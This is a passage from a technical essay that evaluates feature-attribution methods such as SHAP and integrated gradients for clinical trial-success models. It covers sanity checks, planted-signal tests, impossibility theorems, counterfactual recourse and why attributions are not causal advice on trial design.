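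Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backprop failed the first, since its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all, produced very similar maps. Guided Backprop's maps could easily have impressed someone judging them by eye, because the edges they highlighted often belonged to the object in the picture.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the maps still looked much the same. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been replaced by noise. The outline persists because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by each input's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, and a bright pixel usually gets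 a nonzero one.

Trial data can produce the same illusion. Any one protocol contains only a few of the thousands of phrases that Kavalci and Hartshorn's model checks for. If a neural network took the same yes-or-no inputs, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros could give a nonzero attribution only to phrases in the protocol. Even a network with scrambled weights would therefore produce a list of phrases that a clinician recognised. Developers running the randomisation test would have to compare the signs and order of the attributions before and after scrambling, rather than judge whether the list looks relevant. Decision trees have no network weights to scramble, but retraining on shuffled labels works for any model.

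A failure may not always count against the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. Guided Backprop passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. When an image has a single object on a plain background, the maps for a trained network and a scrambled one may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight.

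Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A formula that turned the network's weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. Developers can use the test to reject a method, but they need other evidence before they trust a method that passes.

### Models with known workings

Another approach is to test explanation methods on a model simple enough to read directly. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for tabular data, does this with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The benchmark treats the coefficients as the correct explanation. The table shows results for a model trained on 9,871 credit applications with 23 inputs. The first column of figures gives the average overlap between a method's top inputs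 and those with the largest coefficients. The second gives how far the predicted probability moved when the researchers altered the method's top inputs.

| Method | Overlap with the largest coefficients | Change in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.149 | 0.039 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
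| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |

On these figures, SHAP looks barely better than guessing. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that the benchmark treats one explanation as correct for every applicant, because the coefficients never change. Such an explanation can't show why one applicant scored higher than another. SHAP scored badly because its values also depend on how far each input is from that input's average. The low score isn't evidence that SHAP estimated those values wrongly.

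The second column is inconclusive. If the researchers altered every input by a similar amount, the coefficients would largely determine how far the probability moved, and gradients would score best for the same reason as in the sites-and-enrolment example.

The perfect score for integrated gradients is odd, because the method multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which should make its ranking differ from that of the coefficients, as the Gradient × Input ranking does. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark's version leaves out this multiplication. A developer who chose integrated gradients because of this result might therefore install software that computes something different from what the benchmark tested.

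Agarwal and colleagues also warn against a common mistake in tests with artificial data. Suppose researchers generate labels from inputs A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A model could learn to use C and D and still be accurate, and a faithful attribution would then credit C and D. Researchers who took A and B as the right answer would reject it. The benchmark avoids this in its own artificial data by using independent inputs, so an accurate model has to use the intended ones. Real trial inputs are far from independent, so knowing which inputs determine the outcome in a simulated registry would not be enough to tell which ones a model trained on it uses.

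### Planted signals

Zhou and colleagues controlled what a model used while keeping the data realistic. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned each photograph a new label at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered the images that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A model that ignored the alteration would be right only half the time on average, so a model with high accuracy must be using it.

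The researchers trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For these 70, they measured what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Spreading the attribution evenly over the image would have given 40%.

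This measure is rather strict, because small errors on thousands of pixels can add up to a large share even if the biggest values are in the right place. This should be less of a problem with a few dozen inputs, as when an explanation treats each sentence of the criteria as one input.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can reasonably classify an image as negative because it has no watermark, but the attributions often failed to highlight where the watermark would have been. The same problem occurs with trial data. If a model lowers a trial's score because the trial lacks some feature, and the input for that feature is zero, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives that feature an attribution of zero. SHAP avoids this if the background includes trials that have the feature.

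Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so it must have been using these words. Yet they received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the text. In a variation of the experiment, one network put almost all its attention on the planted words. That result alone would have looked like a clear success, but the average across that network and ten more was about 16%.

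Planting a signal without changing the labels is a less reliable test. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced an early benchmark of this kind and found that some methods assign importance to unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues dispute its ground truth. A network can ignore the planted object if the original image still predicts the label, so a low attribution for that object may be correct.

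### Known and unknown shortcuts

Developers often use attributions to look for shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how well this works in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment, networks estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. The researchers added a hospital tag to the images of one age group. When they added the tag to other images, the resulting network's predictions switched, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

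When the tag was in the image, the attributions highlighted it. The researchers scored each map on its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Integrated gradients scored 0.67, which is moderate (0.5 to 0.7), and Guided Backprop scored 0.81, which is high (above 0.75). LIME similarly exposed the word "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier.

But the maps often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. Integrated gradients scored 0.46 for a normal network that had not learned the shortcut. In a task with dog photographs, it scored 0.79 for the network that used the tag and 0.77 for the one that didn't, so a user could hardly have told the two networks apart from these maps. Adding the tag and checking whether the predictions changed would have worked much better, since this switched one network's predictions and left the other's almost unaffected.

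Unsuspected shortcuts were harder to find. If a user looks only at images without the tag, no map can highlight it. The flawed and normal networks produced different maps for such images, with a similarity of about 0.35 for integrated gradients, but a user would rarely have a normal network to compare against or know what the difference meant. None of the methods reliably revealed a shortcut based on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

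*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Evidence from text is mixed. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study by Bastings and colleagues, in which each method's success depended on the task, the dataset and the kind of shortcut.

The obvious shortcut for a trial-success model is leakage, for example through final enrolment figures. If a developer already suspects leakage, a large attribution for enrolment would support that suspicion, and the developer could confirm it by replacing the final figures with the planned ones. A developer who doesn't suspect leakage might see the same attribution and conclude that the model reasonably gives large trials a higher chance of success.

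### Recent work on tables and health records

Researchers who build clinical models have been slow to adopt these tests. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, reviewed 89 publications and found no common practice of evaluating explanations quantitatively. They recommend testing explanations on artificial data with known generating factors. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, report that recent studies of cancer patients' records mostly use tree-based models explained with SHAP, and often still assess only whether the explanation looks plausible. Among other remedies, they propose checking explanations against the model's computations and reporting how much SHAP values vary when researchers resample the data.

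*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of gradient-boosted models of diabetes and credit risk, which are tabular models similar to Kavalci and Hartshorn's. It scores each explanation by whether it correctly predicts if an edit to the inputs will raise or lower the predicted probability, so guessing would be right half the time. This is close to what a sponsor wants to know before rewriting a protocol, although an explanation can get the direction right and still be badly wrong about the size of the change.

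### A proposed test for trial-success models

The test described here is a proposal, not a published procedure. It adapts Zhou and colleagues' advice that developers do a "dry run" of an attribution method on a model that must be using a known feature before they apply the method to the real model.

The developer starts with past trials whose outcomes are known, such as the 17,538 in the HINT dataset, and adds one sentence to the eligibility criteria of each. The sentence has two wordings with the same meaning, such as "Participants must be able to attend all visits" and "Participants must be able to come to every visit". The developer flips a coin to choose the wording for each trial, then picks 30% of the trials at random and overwrites their outcomes, recording a success for the first wording and a failure for the second.

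The effect of the wording is now known to be exactly 30 percentage points for every trial. A trial that originally had a probability p of success has a probability of 0.7p + 0.3 with the first wording and 0.7p with the second. Because the coin flip is unrelated to everything else about the trial, no other input can duplicate the information in the wording.

Next, the developer retrains the model, swaps the wording in each test trial, and measures how far the score moves. The attributions should be judged against this measured change, because they are supposed to describe the model and not the data. If the score moves by about 30 points and the model adds this effect to its other calculations, the marginal Shapley value should be close to +15 for the first wording and −15 for the second, since each appears in half of the background trials. This assumes that the attributions are in percentage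 points and that SHAP fills in the sentence from other trials instead of deleting it. If the score barely moves, the model has not learned the signal, and the attributions can't be tested on it.

The developer should also add a second sentence that has no effect on the outcomes, and choose between two wordings of it with another coin flip. Swapping the wording should hardly change the score, and the sentence's attribution should be close to zero. If a method often ranks this sentence above the first one, it is producing false positives.

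The developer can compare SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and attention weights with a random ranking. If the explanation has 27 inputs (the drug, the disease and 25 sentences), a random ranking will put the planted sentence first 3.7% of the time and in the top three 11% of the time. A useful method should do far better, but it needn't put the sentence first in every trial, because the disease may affect some scores more than the sentence does. If the developer overwrites all of the outcomes instead of 30%, the planted sentence should always come first.

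A weaker version, with 10% of the outcomes overwritten, would show whether the methods can detect smaller effects. With 10,000 training trials, the success rates for the two wordings would typically differ by about one percentage point by chance, so the model should still be able to learn a 10-point effect. Running all three versions with ten random seeds each would take 30 training runs. Each run should use new coin flips, new starting weights and a new sample of background trials, and the developer should publish the results for every seed, since a single run can look much better than the rest.

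A method that fails this test is a poor choice for explaining real forecasts. Passing is weaker evidence in a method's favor, because the planted sentence is independent of the other inputs, while real inputs overlap. The developer will also have tested a retrained model, not the one the sponsor uses. The developer could make the test more realistic by planting the same signal in both the eligibility criteria and the trial summary. Swapping each copy separately would show how much the model relies on each, and the attributions should divide the credit in roughly the same way.

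## Whether attributions show how the prediction would change

A sponsor revising a protocol usually wants to know how the model's prediction would change if part of the plan changed. Even a faithful attribution can mislead them about this. Suppose a model gives trials with few sites a 40% chance of success, trials with a medium number 70%, and trials with many sites 60%, and each group is equally common. The average prediction is 56.7%, so a trial with many sites gets an attribution of about +3.3 points for its number of sites. Moving to a medium number would raise the prediction by 10 points, but a reader who sees the positive attribution could easily conclude that the sponsor should keep the number of sites as it is.

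The attribution compares the trial with an average trial, but the sponsor needs to compare it with the same trial at a medium number of sites. Running the model again with that number would give this comparison.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties. Conditional Shapley values can fail to be linear if inputs are correlated, as when they gave 7.5 points to an input the model never used.

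The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case, and that some of the background lies outside the range the user is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with very different behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but a linear model can't, because its slope is the same everywhere.

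A small example shows how the proof works. Three models predict success from the number of sites alone, and their outputs follow straight lines between the values in the table. We want to explain the score of a trial with 20 sites. Half of the background trials have 5 sites and half have 50.

| Model | 5 sites | 15 sites | 20 sites | 25 sites | 50 sites | Attribution at 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
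| A | 40 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 | +10 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 40 | +10 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | −10 |

Models A and B receive the same attribution, but adding a few sites raises A's score and lowers B's. Models A and C behave identically between 15 and 25 sites, yet their attributions have opposite signs because C scores the background trials higher. Any complete method must give these values because there is only one input.

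Someone who sees only "+10" therefore can't tell whether more sites would raise the score. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by "random guessing". A user has some probability of saying "raises" when more sites raise the score, and some probability of saying "lowers" when they lower it. These are 50% and 50% for a user who flips a coin, and 100% and 0% for one who always says "raises", so they add up to 100% in both cases. The theorem shows that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher total, with each probability measured on the model where the rule does worst.

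This result concerns the whole set of models that a type of network could represent, so it doesn't show that attributions point the wrong way half the time for the networks people actually train. It also excludes inputs with only two or three possible values, such as the yes-or-no phrases in Kavalci and Hartshorn's model.

### Results on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one numerical input by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether higher or lower values gave the higher average output. They then tried to predict the answer from the attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

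This poor result may come partly from the researchers' assumption that increasing an input with a high attribution would raise the output. That assumption can be wrong even for a linear model. In the earlier example, a trial with 10 sites received an attribution of −1, although each extra site would have raised its score by half a point. A user could recover the half point per site by dividing −1 by −2, the difference between the trial's number of sites and the average.

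The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation. The method generally did worse when the baseline was the average of each input than when it was the minimum. No input can be below its minimum, so the sign problem doesn't arise with the minimum as the baseline. But the correction only works if the model is roughly linear between the case and the background. It can't distinguish models A and B above.

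Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of simple curved models with one input. On average, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them, which is a high error rate but better than guessing.

The theorem doesn't rule out attributions working when a user has good reason to think the model is simple. It doesn't apply to plain gradients, which reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change. It also doesn't count against using SHAP to describe how a trial's score differs from the background average.

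Bilodeau and colleagues warn about one use of Shapley values in drug development. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares survival between treatments. The theorem as stated doesn't strictly cover this case, because a sponsor either keeps a criterion or removes it. But a criterion with a value of zero can still affect the hazard ratio, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

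### Relevant inputs with a Shapley value of zero

Suppose a model gives every trial with a large sponsor a score of 50. Trials with a small sponsor get 60 if they have many sites and 20 if they have few. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 45.

Suppose a trial has a large sponsor and many sites. Revealing the sponsor first raises the expected score from 45 to 50, and revealing the sites then leaves it at 50. Revealing the sites first raises it from 45 to 55, and revealing the sponsor then lowers it to 50. The sponsor's contributions of +5 and −5 average to a Shapley value of 0, and the sites' contributions of +10 and 0 average to +5. But changing the sponsor would raise this trial's score to 60, while cutting the number of sites would leave it at 50.

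This example is rescaled from one in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They belong to a group of researchers who argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for ranking inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, base the argument on a logical definition of relevance. A set of inputs X guarantees the prediction for a case v if

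for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

In words, the prediction stays the same whatever happens to the inputs outside X. The set is minimal if dropping any member breaks this guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set. In our example, the sponsor alone guarantees a score of 50, so the sponsor is relevant and the number of sites is not. Equivalently, an input is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs that could alter the prediction if changed, so the definition matters to a sponsor who is considering edits.

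Marques-Silva and Huang give a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs in which the only irrelevant input has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs further examples. These results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts cases on several datasets, but it uses a strict test that counts a case against Shapley values if even one irrelevant input outscores one relevant input.

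A defender of SHAP could reasonably reply that the +5 for sites is correct as a comparison with the background. Learning that a trial has many sites does raise the model's expected score, and the model does use the number of sites when the sponsor is small. But the critics are right that the +5 doesn't show which edits would change the score.

Their definition has its own drawbacks when the output is a probability. Almost every input to HINT could move the score slightly, so almost every input would count as relevant, whether it shifts the score by 0.01 points or by 40. Létoffé and colleagues let the user set a tolerance and treat smaller changes as no change, but which inputs are relevant then depends on the tolerance. If we ignore changes of up to 10 points in our example, the number of sites becomes relevant too, because having many sites guarantees a score of 50 or 60. The definition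 also considers every combination of inputs, including ones that no real trial would have.

The proposed repairs keep Shapley's formula but change the quantity it divides among the inputs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to using the model's average output for each set of inputs. A simple alternative gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In our example, the sponsor would receive a score of 1 and the sites 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) uses the same definitions of relevance and also applies the Banzhaf index, which gives every set of inputs equal weight. Létoffé and colleagues describe "corrected SHAP scores" that are also based on a logical definition of explanation.

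These repairs require a lot of computation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* acknowledges that its replacements are at least as hard to compute as the original. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, accepts that SHAP has theoretical drawbacks and suggests other measures based on the Shapley value. But it notes that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Computing exact relevance is probably infeasible for a network as large as HINT.

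### Searching for the nearest different prediction

A sponsor considering a particular edit can see how much it changes the prediction by running the model on the original and edited protocols, without using any of these scores.

Broader questions take more runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know whether any change of up to 5% in ten inputs would move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That takes 20 seconds at a thousandth of a second per run, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

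Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from the prediction the user wants. A counterfactual explanation is the most similar case that would receive that prediction. To find it, the method looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′),

where x is the actual case, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two cases. The number λ sets how much it matters to reach the target, and the method increases λ until the output is close enough.

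Suppose a trial scores 60, the target is 70, and each extra patient adds 0.1 points. If 100 extra patients count as a distance of 1, the best answer is 90 extra patients with λ = 0.05, which gives a score of 69, and 99 with λ = 0.5, which gives 69.9.

A user can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered case. But *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) describes counterfactuals as offering the user an alternative rather than explaining the model's inner logic.

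The answer also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose the sponsor could reach 70 either by adding 100 patients or by cutting 10 sites, and we divide each change by how much that input typically varies. If enrolment varies by 400 patients and sites by 20, adding patients is the smaller change (0.25 against 0.5). Among phase 2 trials alone, enrolment might vary by only 100 patients. If sites still varied by 20, cutting sites would be the smaller change (0.5 against 1).

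The nearest altered case may also be one the sponsor couldn't turn into a real trial. For instance, the search might replace the disease code with one for a disease that has a better record of trial success. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes two methods that try to avoid this. DiCE adds feasibility constraints and returns several different counterfactuals, and FACE looks for a feasible path from the actual case to the altered one.

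### More patients in HINTPlus

Favita (2024), in *Predictive Modeling for Clinical Trial Completion*, tested how raising enrolment changes the predictions of HINTPlus, a version of HINT that takes enrolment as an extra input and predicts whether a trial will complete. Favita selected recent failed trials, excluding those with no participants, and raised their enrolment by 10%, 20% and 30%. The table shows the percentage of these trials that HINTPlus then predicted would complete.

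| Phase | Failed trials | 10% more patients | 20% more | 30% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 619 | 76.6% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 1,402 | 63.3% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 646 | 85.0% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

The figures don't support Favita's conclusion that these increases can change the outcomes of most of the trials. Going from 10% to 30% more patients changed the forecast for a net 76 of the 2,667 trials, about 3%. The text doesn't state what share of the trials HINTPlus predicted would complete with enrolment unchanged. If the first 10% had about the same effect as the later steps, the shares would be roughly 76%, 61% and 84%. HINTPlus was therefore probably wrong about most of these trials before Favita altered anything. It was trained on data in which 79% to 86% of trials completed, which may have biased it towards predicting completion.

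The altered trials also differ from the ones a sponsor would ask about, because the enrolment figures are probably final numbers, not targets. In the wider dataset, 6,577 trials had an enrolment of zero, which no sponsor would plan. If a trial aimed for 200 patients and stopped after 40, adding 30% gives 52, which still describes a trial that stopped far short of its target, whereas the sponsor would want to know about a trial designed for 260.

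Adding enrolment raised the phase 1 ROC-AUC from about 0.72 to 0.88, a large gain for a single input. This gain may come from the same kind of leakage as in Mota's project. If so, the what-if results accurately show how HINTPlus's predictions change with an enrolment figure that nobody knows when planning a trial.

Favita suggests that artificial patient records could help when recruiting more people is difficult. HINTPlus receives enrolment only as a number, so its forecast would be the same whether the extra patients were real or artificial. A more useful query would start from planned enrolment, report each trial's score before and after the change, and stay within the range of enrolments in similar trials.

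## Why a faithful explanation is not advice on trial design

Running a model on an edited protocol shows how the edit changes the score, but not whether it would make the trial more likely to succeed. The model learned from trials that sponsors designed for their own reasons, and those reasons may also have affected the results.

Statisticians describe this as the difference between observing and intervening. To observe, we look up past trials that had many sites and count how many succeeded. To intervene, we give a trial many sites, whatever its sponsor would otherwise have chosen. The usual notation is P(success | many sites) for the first success rate and P(success | do(many sites)) for the second. A trial-success model estimates the first kind of quantity, and a faithful attribution describes that estimate. The causal effect of having many sites instead of few is

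P(success | do(many sites)) − P(success | do(few sites)),

which can be zero even when the attribution is large.

### Sites that do nothing

Suppose half of all drugs enter a trial with strong evidence from earlier studies, and these succeed 70% of the time. The rest have weak evidence and succeed 30% of the time. The number of sites makes no difference to either group. But sponsors spend more on drugs they believe in, so they use many sites for 80% of the strong drugs and only 20% of the weak ones. In 1,000 trials we would expect the following:

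| Earlier evidence | Sites | Trials | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Many | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Strong | Few | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Weak | Many | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Weak | Few | 400 | 120 | 30% |

Of the 500 trials with many sites, 310 (62%) succeed, compared with 190 (38%) of the 500 with few sites. A model that receives only the number of sites should therefore predict 62% for a trial with many sites and 38% for one with few. The average prediction is 50%, so the faithful attribution for having many sites is +12 percentage points.

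If every trial had many sites, the expected success rate would be the average of the many-site success rates in each evidence group, weighted by that group's share of all trials, which is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%. The same calculation for few sites also gives 50%, so the causal effect of the number of sites is zero. The strength of the evidence is a confounder because it influences both the number of sites and the outcome.

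A sponsor with a weak drug and few sites would see a score of 38%. If the sponsor took the +12 as advice and opened more sites, the score would rise to 62%, but the trial's real chance of success would still be 30%. If every sponsor of a weak drug did this, the success rate among trials with many sites would drop to about 48%, while the model would still predict 62% for those trials.

Giving the model the strength of the evidence as a second input would solve the problem here. The model would learn to predict 70% or 30% whatever the number of sites, and the marginal Shapley value for sites would be zero. In practice, a developer may have only a rough measure of that strength. Suppose the measure is right for 80% of drugs, regardless of the number of sites. Most of the false effect would then remain. Among drugs with the same measured strength, trials with many sites would still succeed about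 18 percentage points more often than trials with few, compared with 24 points without the measure.

### Mediators, selection and leakage

Besides suggesting an effect that doesn't exist, as in the sites example, a faithful attribution can miss a real effect that works through another factor, called a mediator. Suppose sponsors flip a coin to decide whether to keep a restrictive exclusion rule, so nothing confounds its effect. Without the rule, 80% of them plan a large enrolment, and with it only 40% do. Large trials succeed 60% of the time and small ones 40%, whether or not they have the rule. Dropping the rule therefore raises the average chance of success from 48% to 56%. But a model that receives both the rule and the enrolment size can predict the outcome from enrolment alone, so a faithful attribution gives the rule zero.

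Selection can also create an association, because a registry contains only the trials that sponsors chose to run. Suppose large and small sponsors propose equally good drugs, with the same success rates as before. Large sponsors run every trial they propose, but small ones can raise money only for drugs with strong evidence. In the registry, small sponsors then succeed 70% of the time and large ones 50%. A faithful attribution would assign about 13 points to having a small sponsor, although sponsor size has no effect on whether a drug works.

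Researchers also introduce selection when they choose which records to use. Kavalci and Hartshorn kept trials whose status on 6 July 2022 was completed, terminated or withdrawn. A trial planned to run for four years from 2020 would normally be in that dataset only if it had stopped early. Any feature that marks long trials, such as a survival endpoint, could therefore look like a cause of failure. Restricting the data to trials that were due to finish before 6 July 2022 would remove most of this bias.

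With leakage, the outcome influences the recorded input. Suppose every trial plans 40 sites, 80% of trials finish, and the rest stop after opening 10. If the registry lists only the sites that opened, a model trained on the final records will learn that 40 sites means success and 10 means failure. A sponsor planning a sound 10-site trial would get a low score, and a faithful explanation would attribute that score to the number of sites. Leakage also makes the model look more accurate on past trials than it will be on new ones, so a high ROC-AUC on past trials doesn't rule it out.

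### Editing a protocol until the model approves

All of these problems affect Kavalci and Hartshorn's proposal that clinicians edit the features SHAP flags and rerun the model until it predicts success. Their data contain a likely case of confounding. Of the trials that accepted healthy volunteers, 7% failed, compared with 17% of those that didn't. Many trials with healthy volunteers are short safety studies, which are easier to finish. A sponsor testing a cancer drug couldn't get the lower failure rate by enrolling people without cancer, yet one of the features SHAP flagged in the paper's first example was "doesn't accept healthy volunteers".

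The loop can also miss good changes. If the clinicians delete the restrictive exclusion rule from the draft but leave planned enrolment unchanged, the score will stay the same, and they may put the rule back.

Repeating the loop makes things worse, because it favours edits the model overrates. Suppose clinicians try 20 edits that have no real effect, and the model misjudges each one by a random amount, typically 3 points. If they keep every edit that raises the score, and the errors simply add up, they can expect the score to rise by about 24 points, from 40% to 64%, without any change in the trial's prospects.

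Before using such a loop, a sponsor should check which version of the registry the model's inputs came from. Kavalci and Hartshorn note that an earlier study by Follett and colleagues used information available before each trial started, but they describe no such restriction on their own July 2022 extract. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps past versions of each record, so a developer could rebuild the inputs from the versions that predate the first patient's enrollment. If accuracy fell sharply with those inputs, the original model was probably relying on leakage.

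Using early versions would not remove confounding or selection. The reasons trials stop also limit what editing the criteria could achieve. Of the 28,098 terminated or withdrawn trials with a stated reason, the reason involved recruitment or enrolment in 9,260 (33%).

### Improving the score or improving the trial

Researchers use the term "recourse" for advice on how to turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a counterfactual explanation describes a case with a better score but doesn't tell the user which actions would produce it. Changing one input in the real world often changes others. They therefore look for the action a that minimises

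cost(a), subject to f( x(a) ) ≥ t,

where t is the score the user needs and x(a) is the full set of inputs after the action, including its knock-on effects. Working out x(a) requires a causal model of how the inputs influence one another. In the exclusion-rule example, the search would take into account that dropping the rule often leads to a larger enrolment, so it could find the edit that the loop missed.

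This still aims at the score. In the sites example, opening more sites raises the score to 62%, so it counts as successful recourse. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, call this acceptance and distinguish it from improvement, which means changing the real outcome for the better. Their method recommends an action only if the outcome itself becomes likely enough, so the condition is roughly

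P( success | do(a), what we know about this trial ) ≥ γ,

where γ is the chance of success the user wants. More sites would fail this test for the weak drug. They also design the predictor to stay accurate after people have followed the advice, which the sites-only model doesn't. These guarantees depend on having the right causal model, and nobody has an established one for clinical trials.

An intensive-care model shows how easily explaining a prediction can be confused with finding ways to change the outcome. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) learned a causal graph from hospital records and used it to choose the inputs for predicting six conditions. For each input they report a "controlled direct effect", which they calculate by altering the input and measuring the change in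 the prediction. The inputs they selected as causes of acute kidney injury include creatinine, which they also describe as a diagnostic marker for it. Diluting a blood sample would lower the creatinine reading and probably the predicted risk, but it would not help the patient's kidneys.

### The warning in the SHAP documentation

*Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists unjustified causal interpretation among the common mistakes. The SHAP package's documentation includes a longer warning, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and three colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true effect of every factor on whether a customer renewed. They then trained gradient-boosted trees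 on eight features and compared the SHAP values with the true effects.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP values | Reason for any mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | Sales staff offer discounts to customers who need it less |
| Advertising spend | None | Positive | It tracks usage and recent upgrades |
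| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but too small | Some of the credit goes to a mediator |
| State of the economy | Positive | About right | None |

SHAP ranked discounts, advertising and bug reports as the three most important features, but its values were wrong about the real effects of all three. The values described the model correctly, and the model was useful for forecasting revenue, but a manager who treated the values as advice would have cut discounts and added bugs.

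The advertising result is more dangerous than the bug result because it looks reasonable. Somebody would probably question the bug result, which looks absurd. An attribution for a trial-success model that credits the number of sites is dangerous in the same way as the advertising result, since most people would expect more sites to help.

Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning for cases where the data include every confounder. The method has three steps:

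1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Test whether what is left over in the feature, after subtracting the first model's predictions, predicts what is left over in the outcome.

In the sites example, the first model would predict an 80% chance of many sites for strong drugs and a 20% chance for weak ones. The second would predict success rates of 70% and 30%. Within each group, trials with more sites than expected succeed no more often than the others, so the third step gives an effect of zero. In the simulation, the method correctly found no evidence of an effect from advertising (p = 0.85).

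Double machine learning got the effect of discounts wrong because the customer's need for the product was not in the data. It still estimated a large negative effect after controlling for every other observed feature. A trial developer who has no record of the earlier evidence would have the same problem.

Unlike with confounders, an analyst should not control for mediators, because doing so removes part of the effect. In the simulation's code, each sales call adds 0.005 to a customer's renewal score directly, 0.015 through other interactions, and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. The direct effect is about an eighth of the total. An analyst therefore has to decide which features are confounders and which are mediators, and often can't tell from the data alone.

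Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for a feature when in doubt, since this tends to hide real effects rather than create false ones. An important exception is that controlling for something two factors both influence can create an association between them. The registry example works this way, because the sponsor's size and the evidence both determine whether a trial takes place.

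### Randomised comparisons

Randomisation solves the problem of unmeasured confounders because chance, instead of a sponsor's judgement, decides which design a trial gets. But whole trials are hard to randomise. If 80% of trials finish and a design change would raise this to 85%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 900 trials in each group, more than any one company could run.

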